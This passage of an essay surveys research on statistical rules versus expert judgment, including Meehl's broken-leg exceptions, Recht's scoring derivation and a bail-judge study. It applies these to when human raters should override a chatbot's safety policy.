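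An equal-weights rule can be used even when nobody can measure an outcome. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and opponents said these caused worse injuries. Both sides were arguing about particular bullets, so two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally. This rule picked a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the police's existing one, and the city council accepted it. There was no later outcome to check the rule's accuracy against, but the case shows that people who disagree about weights can still settle on a rule, as people writing a safety policy also have to do.

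### Why experience teaches so little

Dawes and colleagues doubt that clinicians have had much opportunity to learn good weights, even after thousands of cases. Few psychologists look up their clients years later to see whether a prognosis was right. Those who do may not have written the prognosis down, and people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

Better follow-up might not be enough either. Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed experiments in which people practised a judgment task for about a hundred trials on average. People improved with practice, but being told the correct answer after each trial gave no detectable advantage over getting no feedback, after adjusting for task difficulty and initial performance. Telling people how the cues relate to the outcome, which is roughly the information in an actuarial table, did help. The same review found that experts were more consistent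 than novices, after adjusting for differences between tasks, but the weights they gave the cues were no closer to the right ones.

Experts also learn from skewed samples. An admissions officer sees how the applicants she admitted turned out, but not how those she rejected would have done. If the programme is good, most of those she admits will succeed, and she may take this as proof of her judgment. Dawes compares her to a waiter who decides that some customers are poor tippers, serves them carelessly and gets a small tip. A rule fitted to records can have the same gap. Burgess's 3,000 men had all been paroled, so his tally can't show how the men the board kept in prison would have behaved on parole.

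People stay confident in expert judgment despite this evidence because successes against the odds are easy to remember. A professor recalls the student with the unpromising test score who got a doctorate, and forgets the others with similar scores who didn't. Once people know an outcome, they can nearly always find something in a person's history that seems to explain it, but they don't look for others with the same history whose lives went differently. A dean once dismissed a formula that correlated .4 with students' later ratings, against .2 for the committee, by saying "Twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the dean was assuming somebody could predict the 84% of the variation that the formula left unexplained.

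The argument from overconfidence rests more on anecdote than the rest of the case does. Overconfidence leads experts to keep using poor weights without thinking to check them, though it doesn't by itself make a forecast wrong. Dawes suggests that skeptical clinicians record their predictions before the outcomes are known and tally them later.

### Recht's derivation

Recht looks at how judgments are scored rather than at the psychology behind them. His derivation adapts a 1945 argument by the statistician Abraham Wald.

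A forecaster has some recorded data $x$ about each of $N$ people and makes a forecast $p$ for each one. The outcome $y$ is later 1 or 0, for example reoffended or didn't. Everyone agrees beforehand on a score $S(p,y)$, where lower is better. The forecaster's result is the average score over all $N$ people.

Under Meehl's conditions the forecaster has nothing to go on except $x$, so two people with the same data must get the same forecast. We can therefore sort people into groups with identical data. Call the number of people in a group $n_x$ and the share of them whose outcome is 1 $q_x$. The average cost is then

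$$S_{\text{avg}} = \sum_x \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

Each bracket contains the forecast for only one group, so we can choose the best forecast for each group separately. That forecast depends only on the score and on $q_x$, which is how often people with those data had the outcome. An actuarial table records this frequency.

Take 100 invented parolees, about whom we know only the number of previous convictions. A mistake costs 1 and a correct forecast costs nothing.

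| Previous convictions | Men | Reoffended | Mistakes if we forecast "stays out" | Mistakes if we forecast "reoffends" | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 5 | 45 | stays out |
| One or two | 30 | 12 | 12 | 18 | stays out |
| Three or more | 20 | 14 | 14 | 6 | reoffends |

The best forecasts make 5 + 12 + 6 = 23 mistakes. Suppose a psychiatrist with the same data has a hunch that ten of the men in the middle group will reoffend. If her hunch carries no information, about four of the ten will. The table predicts that none of them will, so it makes about four mistakes on these men, while she makes about six.

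A different scoring rule can change the forecasts. If missing a new offence counts five times as much as a false alarm, the middle group's total penalty is 60 for forecasting "stays out" and 18 for "reoffends", so its forecast switches to "reoffends". The other two groups keep theirs. The forecaster might instead give a probability and be scored by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The best forecasts are then the group rates, 10%, 40% and 70%, with an average penalty of about 0.16. Forecasting either 0% or 100% for each person, as Allport's idea of certain individual fates might suggest, gives an average penalty of at least 0.23 on the same data.

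Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people agree how to score decisions, the scoring method determines the best way to make them. He therefore calls the contest between clinicians and statistical rules a rigged game.

He takes this as a guide to where the finding applies. The question must have a few possible answers, fixed in advance. The data must be machine-readable, though a clinician may still have to observe a patient and write down what she sees. This condition excludes less than it did in 1954, because language models can now process the free text in health records. Future cases must also resemble past ones. Populations change, and rules that nobody updates lose accuracy. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades after they stop working well.

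Dawes and colleagues answered the last point by arguing that rules can be updated, often more systematically than people can. They cite a 1980 study in which Rubin predicted students' results at 82 law schools from college grades and an admission test. Rubin adjusted each school's weights partway towards the average for all the schools. On new data, these adjusted weights generally did better than either the school's own weights from the year before or the overall average. Such updating works for gradual change. But if new cases have outcomes quite unlike anything in the records, Recht thinks neither the clinician nor the table can predict them.

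### How much the derivation explains

Scoring by averages does not guarantee that a rule will beat a clinician. The unbeatable rule in Recht's derivation uses rates that nobody knows until all the outcomes are in, whereas the rules in the studies since the 1920s had to use old records, equal weights or a count of good signs. Some of them were far from optimal, and the algebra allows a good clinician to beat a mediocre rule. In Goldberg's data, the best weighted sum of the scales had a validity of .46, which no other weighted sum of them could exceed. The average clinician scored .28, but the derivation doesn't require a score that low.

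The best forecast depends only on the data, so a person could in principle match it by knowing the right rates and applying them every time. The derivation therefore doesn't show that people must forecast worse than a rule. Lens model studies suggest that in practice people fall short, partly because they are inconsistent and often more because they weight the evidence poorly.

The derivation also assumes that the clinician and the rule have the same data, but in many of the studies the clinicians had more. For example, a psychiatrist might learn in an interview that ten of the 30 men with one or two convictions are going back to live with their old gang. If eight of those ten reoffend, and four of the other twenty do, then predicting that the ten will reoffend cuts the mistakes in that group from 12 to 6 and the total from 23 to 17. The table can't match her until someone adds the gang information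 to it. Clinicians in many studies could have used their extra information this way, yet most of them, like Sarbin's counsellors, did no better than the rule.

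## The broken-leg case and its look-alikes

The psychiatrist who learns that ten parolees are going back to their old gang has a useful fact that the table lacks, but it doesn't settle what any one of them will do, since two of the ten stay out of trouble. The extra fact does settle the matter in Meehl's best-known example, from his 1954 book. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the movies on a given night, and it gives a certain professor a probability of 0.90. After learning that the professor has just broken his leg, the sociologist should no longer expect him to go. Grove and Meehl retell the story with a probability of 0.84 and put the professor in a hip cast, which makes it clear that he can't get there.

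### Why the leg is missing from the formula

The sociologist could hardly have included a broken leg in his equation. Suppose he collected records on 500 people, and one person in a thousand has a leg in plaster on any given Friday. The chance that nobody in his sample does is 61%. If one person does, he can't tell from a single case how much weight a broken leg should get. Dividing people into finer groups doesn't help either. As Grove and Meehl point out, ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups, which is more than two groups for every person in this sample. Adding the professor's own moviegoing record to the equation doesn't help if he has never broken a leg before.

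Grove and Meehl argue that even facts this rare matter, because a wrong prediction matters to the patient it concerns, however unusual he is, and because many different rare facts can together affect a sizable group of patients. If 200 unrelated facts could each overturn a prediction, and each occurred in one case in a thousand, about 18% of cases would contain at least one. A company whose chatbot handles a million conversations a day would encounter a one-in-100,000 circumstance about ten times a day.

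### What makes the leg decisive

In 1957 Meehl returned to the example in an article called *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He gave four conditions that the broken leg meets:

- The fact is objective. Anyone who doubts it can look at the cast or the X-ray.
- Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect and widely attested. People of every background and training have seen that a badly broken leg keeps its owner at home.
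- It doesn't interact with other factors. The leg keeps a shy professor at home, and it would keep a sociable one at home too.
- No doubtful theory comes between the fact and the prediction. The sociologist needs only a rough idea of how walking works.

The sociologist can be confident in his override even if nobody in his sample had a broken leg. A broken leg is an immobilising injury, and going to the movies requires moving about. Many people have seen such injuries prevent such activities, and their experience applies to the movies too. His override therefore also relies on frequencies, but they come from a far larger class of cases than his sample.

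Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones, whose clinician wants to set aside a formula because he thinks Jones has a mother problem. Suppose the formula predicts that Jones will stay in psychotherapy, but the clinician expects him to drop out. The clinician may be right, but the mother problem meets none of the four conditions.

Jones's trouble with his mother is the clinician's inference from things Jones said and did, not an objective fact, and a colleague might infer something else. In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) warned that over a few hours or days of unsystematic observation, almost anyone will do a few things that fit almost any trait. Nobody controls which of these an observer notices and remembers. He also described the "Barnum effect", in which a clinician says something true of practically every patient, such as that he has inner conflicts.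 If most patients have some trouble with their mothers, the observation can't distinguish Jones from the patients who stayed.

The link to dropping out is also uncertain, because plenty of people with difficult mothers presumably finish therapy. Jones's trouble with his mother might matter only if the therapist is an older woman, or it might be what makes him want treatment. The clinician also needs a theory to connect the mother to the missed appointments, perhaps that Jones will transfer his resentment to the therapist, and psychologists from different schools disagree about such theories.

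Meehl wasn't hostile to this kind of thinking. He practised psychotherapy for almost thirty years and kept a couch and a picture of Freud in his office, but he objected to how confidently people reached such conclusions. He wrote that a therapist can listen to a patient for fifty or a hundred hours and still be puzzled, yet the same therapist will explain a stranger's inner life at a case conference after ten minutes with him.

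The clinician might answer that he has treated three men with mother problems and all three dropped out. Suppose 60% of patients stay in therapy and a mother problem makes no difference. The chance that three such patients would all drop out is then about 6%, which may look like fair evidence. But the clinician could have noticed many other things about his patients. If he has seen three patients with each of 20 unrelated features, there is a 73% chance that all three patients with at least one of those features dropped out by luck. Three people with broken legs who stayed home would be equally weak evidence if the sociologist knew of no others. But he can rely on a much larger class of people with broken legs, while the clinician has no agreed class of "people with mother problems" who nearly always drop out.

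The four conditions describe a case in which overriding the rule is beyond dispute, but a weaker case might also deserve an override. Meehl thought it perfectly clear that people should sometimes use their heads instead of the formula, but "most emphatically not clear" when, and he thought such occasions were much rarer than most clinicians supposed. Near-certain predictions about behaviour are hard to find. Grove and Meehl had to imagine one, in which someone who repeatedly scores 75 on IQ tests, and is intellectually disabled by other standards too, is predicted not to earn a doctorate in theoretical physics. In less certain cases, whether to trust a clinician depends on how often such overrides have been right. Recht notes that Meehl never denied clinicians might be good at spotting oddities, but wanted someone to check their guesses.

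Meehl also suggested building some exceptions into the procedure as "Stop" items, facts that rule out using the formula. The sociologist could list a leg in plaster, a hospital stay and a prison sentence. A clerk could check the list, so nobody would need clinical judgment to decide when to set the formula aside. But the list only covers exceptions that someone has thought of, and it doesn't always supply a replacement prediction.

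A Stop item is different from giving an expert a veto. In Grove and Meehl's example, a life insurer's examining physician reports facts about the applicant's health and makes a recommendation, but if the recommendation conflicts with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the finding.

### A painkiller and a failing liver

Suppose a chatbot's safety policy permits stating the standard maximum dose of common painkillers, which is printed on the packet. A user with a bad back asks how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) he can take in a day, and the chatbot gives the usual limit for a healthy adult, four grams. The answer complies with the policy. But earlier in the conversation, while getting help with a letter to his employer, the user mentioned that he was on sick leave with liver failure. The liver breaks down paracetamol, so a dose that most adults tolerate could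 seriously harm him. A rater who has read the whole conversation marks the answer as harmful.

This case is nearly as clear as the broken leg. The rater needs only the well-established fact that a failing liver processes the drug poorly, not a theory about the user's motives. The user's age, weight and drinking may affect how much danger he is in, but none of them would make four grams the right figure to give him.

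The outcome here could mean either injury to the patient or the verdict on the answer. Not every patient with liver failure who took four grams would be injured, so liver failure predicts injury less reliably than a broken leg predicts staying at home. But the rater is judging the answer, and almost all doctors and pharmacists would agree that nobody should simply give this man the standard maximum. His illness makes that verdict close to certain.

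The objectivity of the fact is the weakest point. Everyone can read what he typed, but the chatbot has only his word that he is ill. But he had little reason to invent the illness, because he mentioned it in connection with something else and it gets him a more cautious answer. If he isn't ill, the extra caution does little harm.

The subclass argument works here too. The rater needs no record of earlier conversations about paracetamol and liver failure, because liver failure belongs to a familiar class of illnesses that lower the safe dose of many drugs. The policy writers could write a Stop item for this class, telling raters not to apply the clause when a user has mentioned an illness that lowers the safe dose of the drug. This would also cover a user with kidney disease who asks about ibuprofen, but somebody would have to judge which illnesses count for which drugs. An item that named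 only liver failure and paracetamol would be easy to apply mechanically but would miss the user with kidney disease.

The rater may also have done better only because she read more. If the grader received just the last question and answer, it could not have taken the illness into account. A fair comparison would give both the whole conversation and then check whether the clause as written still led the grader to approve the answer.

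### Cases that resemble an exception

People often disagree with a rule with no special fact in mind. Grove and Meehl suspect that this explains many, perhaps most, disagreements between clinicians and formulas. In these cases, the clinician has the same facts as the formula but weights them badly or inconsistently, as Goldberg's clinicians did.

Other disagreements come with a reason that can sound like a broken-leg exception. The table applies Meehl's conditions to the painkiller case and to five other cases that people could mistake for exceptions.

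| Case | Objective fact | Near-perfect link | No interaction | No doubtful theory | How it compares with the broken leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception: the painkiller and liver failure | Nearly | Yes | Yes | Yes | A close match |
| Coverage gap: stopping a prescribed drug overnight | Yes, if the user names the drug | For some drugs | No | Yes | The rule gives no verdict to reverse |
| Outdated rule: regulators lower the maximum dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The fact affects every case of this kind |
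| Misread request: "kill a process" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule is right once someone reads the request correctly |
| Value disagreement: a rater objects to permitted erotic fiction | No | No | Not applicable | No | The rater rejects the rule's purpose |
| Unverified claim: "I'm a nurse" | No | No | No | No | The fact itself is in doubt |

Two rows meet all four conditions without being exceptions, so the conditions alone can't identify a broken-leg case. The fact must also be rare and must reverse the verdict of a correctly applied rule.

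#### Coverage gaps

A user who asks how to stop taking a prescribed drug overnight may need a careful answer. Suddenly stopping benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, after long use can cause seizures, while many other drugs are safe to stop at once. The right answer depends on the combination of the drug, the dose and how long the user has been taking it, so a single fact can't settle the case as the broken leg did.

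But a rater facing a gap in the policy doesn't have to meet Meehl's conditions. Those conditions are meant to justify setting aside a verdict, and here the policy hasn't given one. Her judgment only has to be better than whatever would happen without it.

If the policy ends with a clause permitting everything it doesn't mention, it formally covers every request, so a rater who objects to an answer the clause permits is overriding the policy. This override may be easier to defend than most because nobody considered that kind of request when writing the clause.

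#### Outdated rules

Suppose regulators lower the maximum daily dose of paracetamol from four grams to three, but the policy still gives four. Anyone can check the new figure, and the case meets all of Meehl's conditions. However, the chatbot's old answer is now wrong for every user, whatever their circumstances. Similarly, if every movie theatre in the professor's town closed, the sociologist would need a new equation rather than a separate override for each resident.

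Correcting cases one at a time would also make the training data inconsistent. Raters who had heard about the change would mark the old figure as wrong while the others kept approving it, so the authors need to correct the figure itself.

An outdated rule is harder to notice when the world changes gradually. For instance, scammers might start using a kind of request that used to be harmless. A rater who has seen three suspicious examples is in much the same position as the clinician with three patients. She may have spotted a real change, but three cases can't establish it, and the rest of the records might show that nothing has changed.

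#### Misread requests

In computing, to "kill" a process is to force a running program to stop. If a grader or a hurried rater mistakes a question about this for a request for advice on violence, the policy will require a refusal. Correcting the mistake doesn't override the policy, because the same policy gives the right verdict once the question is classified correctly. Similarly, a parole clerk who typed a man's age as 52 instead of 25 can correct the error without departing from the actuarial table.

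Some corrections fix a factual mistake made by whoever read the request. If a developer comparing human judgment with a policy counts every such correction as a case in which people beat the rule, the policy will look worse than it is.

Some requests can't be read with this much confidence. "How do I get rid of my neighbour's dog?" could come from someone who wants to complain about barking or from someone thinking of poison. A rater who settles on one meaning is guessing what the user intends, not observing an objective fact, and her guess may rest partly on a doubtful theory about how people phrase things.

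#### Disagreements about values

Suppose a policy allows erotic fiction for adults, and a rater marks down every such story because she finds the genre degrading. She knows nothing about any particular story that the policy's writers overlooked, and people who know the same facts disagree with her. She may have a good argument for changing the policy, but it applies to all stories of this kind.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer distinguished a rule's wording from the purpose behind it. A restaurant might ban dogs so that customers can eat in peace, but the ban's wording would also cover a sleeping dog that bothers nobody. Similarly, the painkiller clause exists to give people safe information about doses, and following its wording defeats that purpose for a man with liver failure. Unlike the rater who dislikes erotic fiction, a rater who overrides this clause can fully agree with the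 policy's aims.

Raters may not realise that they are disagreeing about values. Meehl used the term "sick-sick fallacy" for the habit of seeing people as ill because they live differently from oneself. He wrote that many family psychiatrists had a stereotype of the healthy family and took any departure from it as a sign of pathology, even though their profession officially warned against this. A rater can likewise call an answer "harmful" because it departs from her own values, and sincerely believe that she is reporting a fact about the answer.

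It is harder to tell when she also gives a fact, such as that the user "sounds immature". Meehl admired a law professor, David Bryden, who answered weak arguments with a blank stare and "And therefore?" Asked this, the rater would have to explain how a user's tone shows that he is under 18, and say whether she would have approved the story if he had sounded older. Meehl also saw clinicians accept loose inferences for their own diagnosis and demand strict evidence for a colleague's. A developer could look for this double standard by checking whether the rater gives a user's tone as much weight when it favours an answer she dislikes.

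#### Unverified claims

A user asks what dose of a sedative would be dangerous, and the policy calls for a refusal. He adds that he is a nurse and needs the information for work. A nurse might have a good reason to ask, but the rater's only evidence that he is one is the sentence he typed, and even a real nurse could want the information for a bad purpose. If the rater trusts him because he uses medical terms correctly, she is relying on a theory about how impostors write. How much his job should count as evidence would also depend on what else he has said, such as whether he mentioned wanting to hurt someone.

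Users can also change what they claim when they learn what works, so such a claim is quite unlike a broken leg. Suppose 1,000 people ask this question, of whom 200 are nurses with good reasons, 790 are merely curious, and 10 want to hurt someone. At first all the nurses mention their job and two of the ten dangerous users pretend to be nurses. Two of the 202 people who make the claim are then dangerous, or about 1%, the same as among all 1,000, so the claim hasn't reduced the risk. If the other eight dangerous users learn that the claim gets them an answer, and everyone else behaves as before, the share rises to 10 out of 210, or nearly 5%. The man with liver failure didn't raise this problem, because lying about his illness would only have got him a more cautious answer.

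The user who says their toddler is locked in the neighbour's hot car is also making a claim that nobody can check and that a thief could make up. By Meehl's conditions, it is a weaker exception than the painkiller case. But those conditions concern how sure a rater can be, not how much harm a mistake would do. If the story is true, a refusal could lead to the child's death. The chatbot could tell the user to call the emergency services at once and to break a window if the child is in immediate danger, advice that a thief hardly needs. The policy would still prefer a short refusal. A rater who chooses this answer instead is overriding the policy because of a fact she can't confirm, and she can justify that because the advice would do little harm if the story were false.

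## What happens when people may override the rule

A rater who may override the policy for the child in the hot car may also override it for the man who says he is a nurse, or for the erotic story she finds degrading. Whether this improves her ratings overall depends on how common real exceptions are and how often she mistakes ordinary cases for them.

### How many wrong overrides a good one can pay for

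Let $p$ be the share of all cases that are real exceptions, $s$ the share of those exceptions that the rater catches, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that she wrongly overrides. Assume that only two verdicts are possible, and that the rule is right on every ordinary case and wrong on every exception. Each exception she catches removes a mistake and each wrong override adds one, so her overrides change the accuracy of the ratings by

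$$\Delta = ps - (1-p)f$$

Suppose 2% of answers are exceptions to the rule, and a rater catches 80% of them but wrongly overrides the rule on 5% of ordinary answers. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are exceptions and she catches 160. She also wrongly reverses the rule on 490 of the 9,800 ordinary answers. The rule alone would have made 200 mistakes. With her overrides there are 530, and accuracy falls from 98% to 94.7%. Only 160 of her 650 overrides are correct, or about 25%.

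This rater is good by most standards, since she spots four exceptions in five and leaves 95% of ordinary answers alone. Her overrides still lower accuracy because ordinary answers outnumber exceptions by 49 to 1. If she wrongly overrode only 1% of ordinary answers, she would make 160 correct overrides and 98 wrong ones in 10,000 answers, raising accuracy by 0.6 points.

| Rater | Exceptions caught | Ordinary answers wrongly overridden | Correct overrides per 10,000 | Wrong overrides per 10,000 | Change in accuracy | Share of overrides that are correct |
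|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | −3.3 points | 25% |
| Careful | 80% | 1% | 160 | 98 | +0.6 points | 62% |
| Reluctant | 30% | 0.2% | 60 | 20 | +0.4 points | 75% |

The reluctant rater misses most exceptions but is still much more accurate than the eager one. When exceptions are rare, avoiding wrong overrides matters more than catching exceptions. Catching every exception would raise the eager rater's accuracy by 0.4 points, while cutting her wrong overrides from 5% to 4% of ordinary answers would raise it by about 1 point. Even a rater who never misses an exception is less accurate than the rule alone if she wrongly overrides more than about 2% of ordinary answers. If only one answer in a thousand is an exception, that limit falls to about one in a thousand.

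How often a rater overrides the rule can show that she does it too much, even before anyone checks the individual overrides. If 2% of answers are exceptions and she overrides the rule on 10%, at most a fifth of her overrides can be correct.

Real rules also make mistakes on ordinary cases, so a person can correct some of those mistakes without noticing anything exceptional. With two possible verdicts, overriding improves accuracy only if more than half of the reversed verdicts were wrong. Goldberg's rule for telling psychotic from neurotic patients was right 70% of the time. Someone who reversed its verdicts on a random fifth of the patients would be right about 30% of the time on those patients, and overall accuracy would drop from 70% to 62%. The same random reversals would barely lower the accuracy of a rule that was right 51% of the time, so overriding does the least harm where a rule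 is least reliable.

### When a missed exception is the worse mistake

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Suppose instead that missing an exception is $k$ times as bad as a wrong override, and that a share $c$ of a rater's overrides is correct. Overriding then pays when $ck$ is greater than $1-c$, which is the same as

$$c > \frac{1}{1+k}$$

If a missed exception and a wrong override are equally bad, more than half of the overrides must be correct for overriding to be worthwhile, as before. The eager rater's 25% is enough if a missed exception is more than about three times as bad as a wrong override. In the hot-car case, a missed exception could easily be 100 times as bad ($k = 100$), and overriding would then be worthwhile even if only one such story in fifty were true.

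The case of the nurse who asks about a dangerous dose of a sedative is different. A refusal would make an honest nurse spend a few minutes with a reference book, but an answer could help a liar kill someone. If a wrong override here is ten times as bad as a missed exception, $k$ is 0.1 and about 91% of such overrides would have to be correct. Using a single value of $k$ for all of a rater's work would therefore be wrong for one of these two cases.

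The condition also applies to each group of overrides, and one group can fail it even when the overrides as a whole meet it. Suppose a rater is confident about 100 overrides, of which 90 are right, and doubtful about another 300, of which 60 are right. In total, 150 of her 400 overrides are right, or 37.5%. If a missed exception is twice as bad as a wrong override, more than a third of overrides must be right for them to reduce harm, so hers meet the condition as a whole. But only 20% of the doubtful ones are right, so that group fails it. If a wrong override does one unit of harm, all 400 together prevent a net 50 units, while the confident 100 alone would have prevented 170.

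Choosing $k$ is a value judgment. A rater can nearly always defend her overrides afterwards by saying that the exceptions were very important, so an organisation that wants to test its raters should set $k$ before it counts anything.

### Experts who had the rule's answer in front of them

Most studies comparing rules with experts tested the two separately. A few researchers gave experts the rule's result and let them override it, which is closer to how organisations tend to use rules.

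In 1968, Goldberg gave experts his rule for personality profiles and let them override it. Dawes and colleagues report that the experts' judgments were still less valid than the rule's. Leli and Filskov gave some clinicians the conclusions of their rule for diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. Inexperienced clinicians who had these conclusions were right in 68% of cases, 5 points more than their peers without them. Experienced clinicians who had them were right in 75%, 17 points more than their peers. The rule alone was right in 83%.

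Leli and Filskov's clinicians were therefore more accurate when they could see the rule, but less accurate than the rule alone. Giving clinicians the rule and letting them override it would improve accuracy at a hospital that had relied on unaided clinicians, but reduce it at one that had relied on the rule. Many arguments about human oversight depend on which of these starting points people have in mind.

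People who know a subject well can be more tempted to override a rule. In 1986 Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Christensen asked people to say which baseball players had won the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961. They told everyone, truthfully, that the candidate whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball may have remembered some of the winners, but they did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Neither group matched the 14 correct answers they would have got by following the rule every time.

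Baseball trivia is very different from medicine. Arkes and his co-authors chose a rule with 70% accuracy so that the task would resemble Goldberg's. Dawes and colleagues admit that researchers have tried letting people override a rule in only a few contexts.

Dawes and colleagues offer an explanation that would apply elsewhere. When a person overrides the result of a weighted sum, she adds her inconsistency and any intuition that the sum doesn't capture. Dawes and colleagues say studies have consistently found such intuition to be unrelated to accuracy. If so, she is in the same position as someone who reverses Goldberg's rule at random. Intuition did make Goldberg's clinicians slightly more accurate, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy by more.

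Robyn Dawes secretly tested whether a committee would find exceptions that a rule had missed. The psychology department at the University of Oregon planned to automatically reject graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. In earlier data, the cut-off would have removed 55% of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Dawes told his colleagues that the screening was in place, but if an applicant below the cut-off seemed to have a special strength that grades and scores didn't show, he passed the file to them anyway.

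None of his colleagues noticed, and none of these applicants received a rating high enough to have a chance of admission. According to Dawes and colleagues, this was because for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. A strength that seems to justify an exception in one file often appears in many others, and then it no longer favours the applicant the rule rejected. The test doesn't show that the rejected applicants would have failed, though, because it measured only the committee's own ratings.

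### Managers who hire against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied the introduction of job tests at 15 firms that employ low-skilled service workers, where managers could overrule the test's recommendation. Managers who often hired against the test ended up with worse workers. If they had usually done so because they saw something in an applicant that the test missed, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken.

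Managers who hired low scorers may have had no better applicants, so the study compares managers with similar applicant pools. It is harder to rule out that some managers were hiring for other qualities. The test's advantage was in identifying workers who would stay longer, so a manager who cared more about friendliness than turnover could wrongly look like a poor judge of applicants.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a study by Abaluck and others of doctors treating patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In that study, most departures from the guidelines were not justified by measurable differences in how much the patients stood to benefit, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Some departures may still have been justified, because a doctor may know something about a patient that the researchers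 couldn't measure.

Angelova and colleagues' own bail study is the most thorough attempt to address both doubts. It separates people's skill from their preferences and examines how they used the information that the rule lacked.

### Sixty-two judges and a risk score

In a large mid-Atlantic US city, bail judges decide whether people who have just been arrested wait for trial at home or in jail. The law requires them to release most defendants and to minimise pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. They may not consider guilt or punishment. The study therefore has a clear criterion, which many comparisons of people and rules lack.

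The judges receive recommendations from an actuarial rule. The rule assigns points for facts such as age, previous convictions and whether the defendant is already on parole. Its designers kept only facts with a statistically significant relation to misconduct in local data. The points are converted into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A score of 6 for new arrests produces a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases. Judges may overrule the recommendation for any reason.

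Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation in 18% of the cases. They detained 12% of the people whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

A raw comparison of the judges' results with the algorithm's would be unfair to a judge who disagrees only about how many people to release. Lenient judges can expect more misconduct than strict ones even if they judge people equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 14 misbehave. Now rank the same 100 people by risk score and release the 80 with the lowest scores. If only 11 of those would misbehave, her choices added three offences, and her leniency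 can't explain them. In symbols, the effect of judge $j$'s discretion is

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and $M_{s(j)}$ is the rate among the people the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. A positive figure means that she did worse than the algorithm.

Nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released, and the judge detained some of the 80 people whom the algorithm would release. Angelova and colleagues got round this by using the court's rota, which assigns defendants to judges almost at random at a given time. Different judges therefore see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly all of them. The misconduct rate under a very lenient judge is close to what it would be if everyone went free. The researchers drew a line through all the judges' release rates and misconduct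 rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for the defendants below each of many cut-offs on the risk score, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though that estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 points. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, they again find that 90% did worse than the algorithm, while 10% did better.

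The overall figures also suggest that the judges did worse than chance. Among the defendants they released, 15.9% misbehaved, whereas an estimated 14.7% of all defendants would have misbehaved if everyone had been released. If that estimate is right, the people the judges detained were safer on average than the people they released. Because the judges released 83% of defendants, the figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have misbehaved, although an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would shift this by about six points.

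The 90% estimate depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had assumed nothing about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The researchers also tried a more cautious method. They extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off and allowed for the best and worst behaviour among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse. The 90% estimate is less reliable if the rota was not close to random or if a straight line does not fit the data well. But the court data show that judges saw similar mixes of defendants within a shift, and several other ways of drawing the line gave similar results.

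The judges might have minded a violent crime more than a missed court date, so Angelova and colleagues also tried counting only missed court dates, only new arrests, only violent arrests, or the estimated social cost of each offence. The pattern hardly changed. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller racial disparities than it did, which matters because judges might also have cared about racial fairness. Replacing the simple points system with a machine-learning model raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95%.

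At the judges' existing release rates, the researchers estimate, following the algorithm would prevent about 300 offences a year in this one city.

### Why a judge might not notice

Defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain had a misconduct rate 14.8 percentage points higher than those released on the algorithm's advice. Given the overall rate of 15.9%, their rate works out to a little under 30%. About seven in ten of them therefore came to court and stayed out of trouble, so a judge who tallied these cases would have good reason to feel she had been right to overrule the algorithm.

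Her tally leaves out the people she detained against the rule's advice. She would need to compare the man she released with a score of 6 to the man with a score of 3 whom she kept in jail, but she will never learn how the second man would have behaved if released. The same gap misleads an admissions officer who sees only the students she admitted.

It also shows the limits of the formula $ps - (1-p)f$, which assumes that the rule is right in ordinary cases. Most people the rule recommends detaining would have behaved, so the recommendation is "wrong" about most of them. It can still be right if the court is going to detain somebody, because everyone else is even less likely to misbehave.

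Public pressure changes how often judges override the algorithm without improving their overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions soon returned to normal after the election, and misconduct rates changed little.

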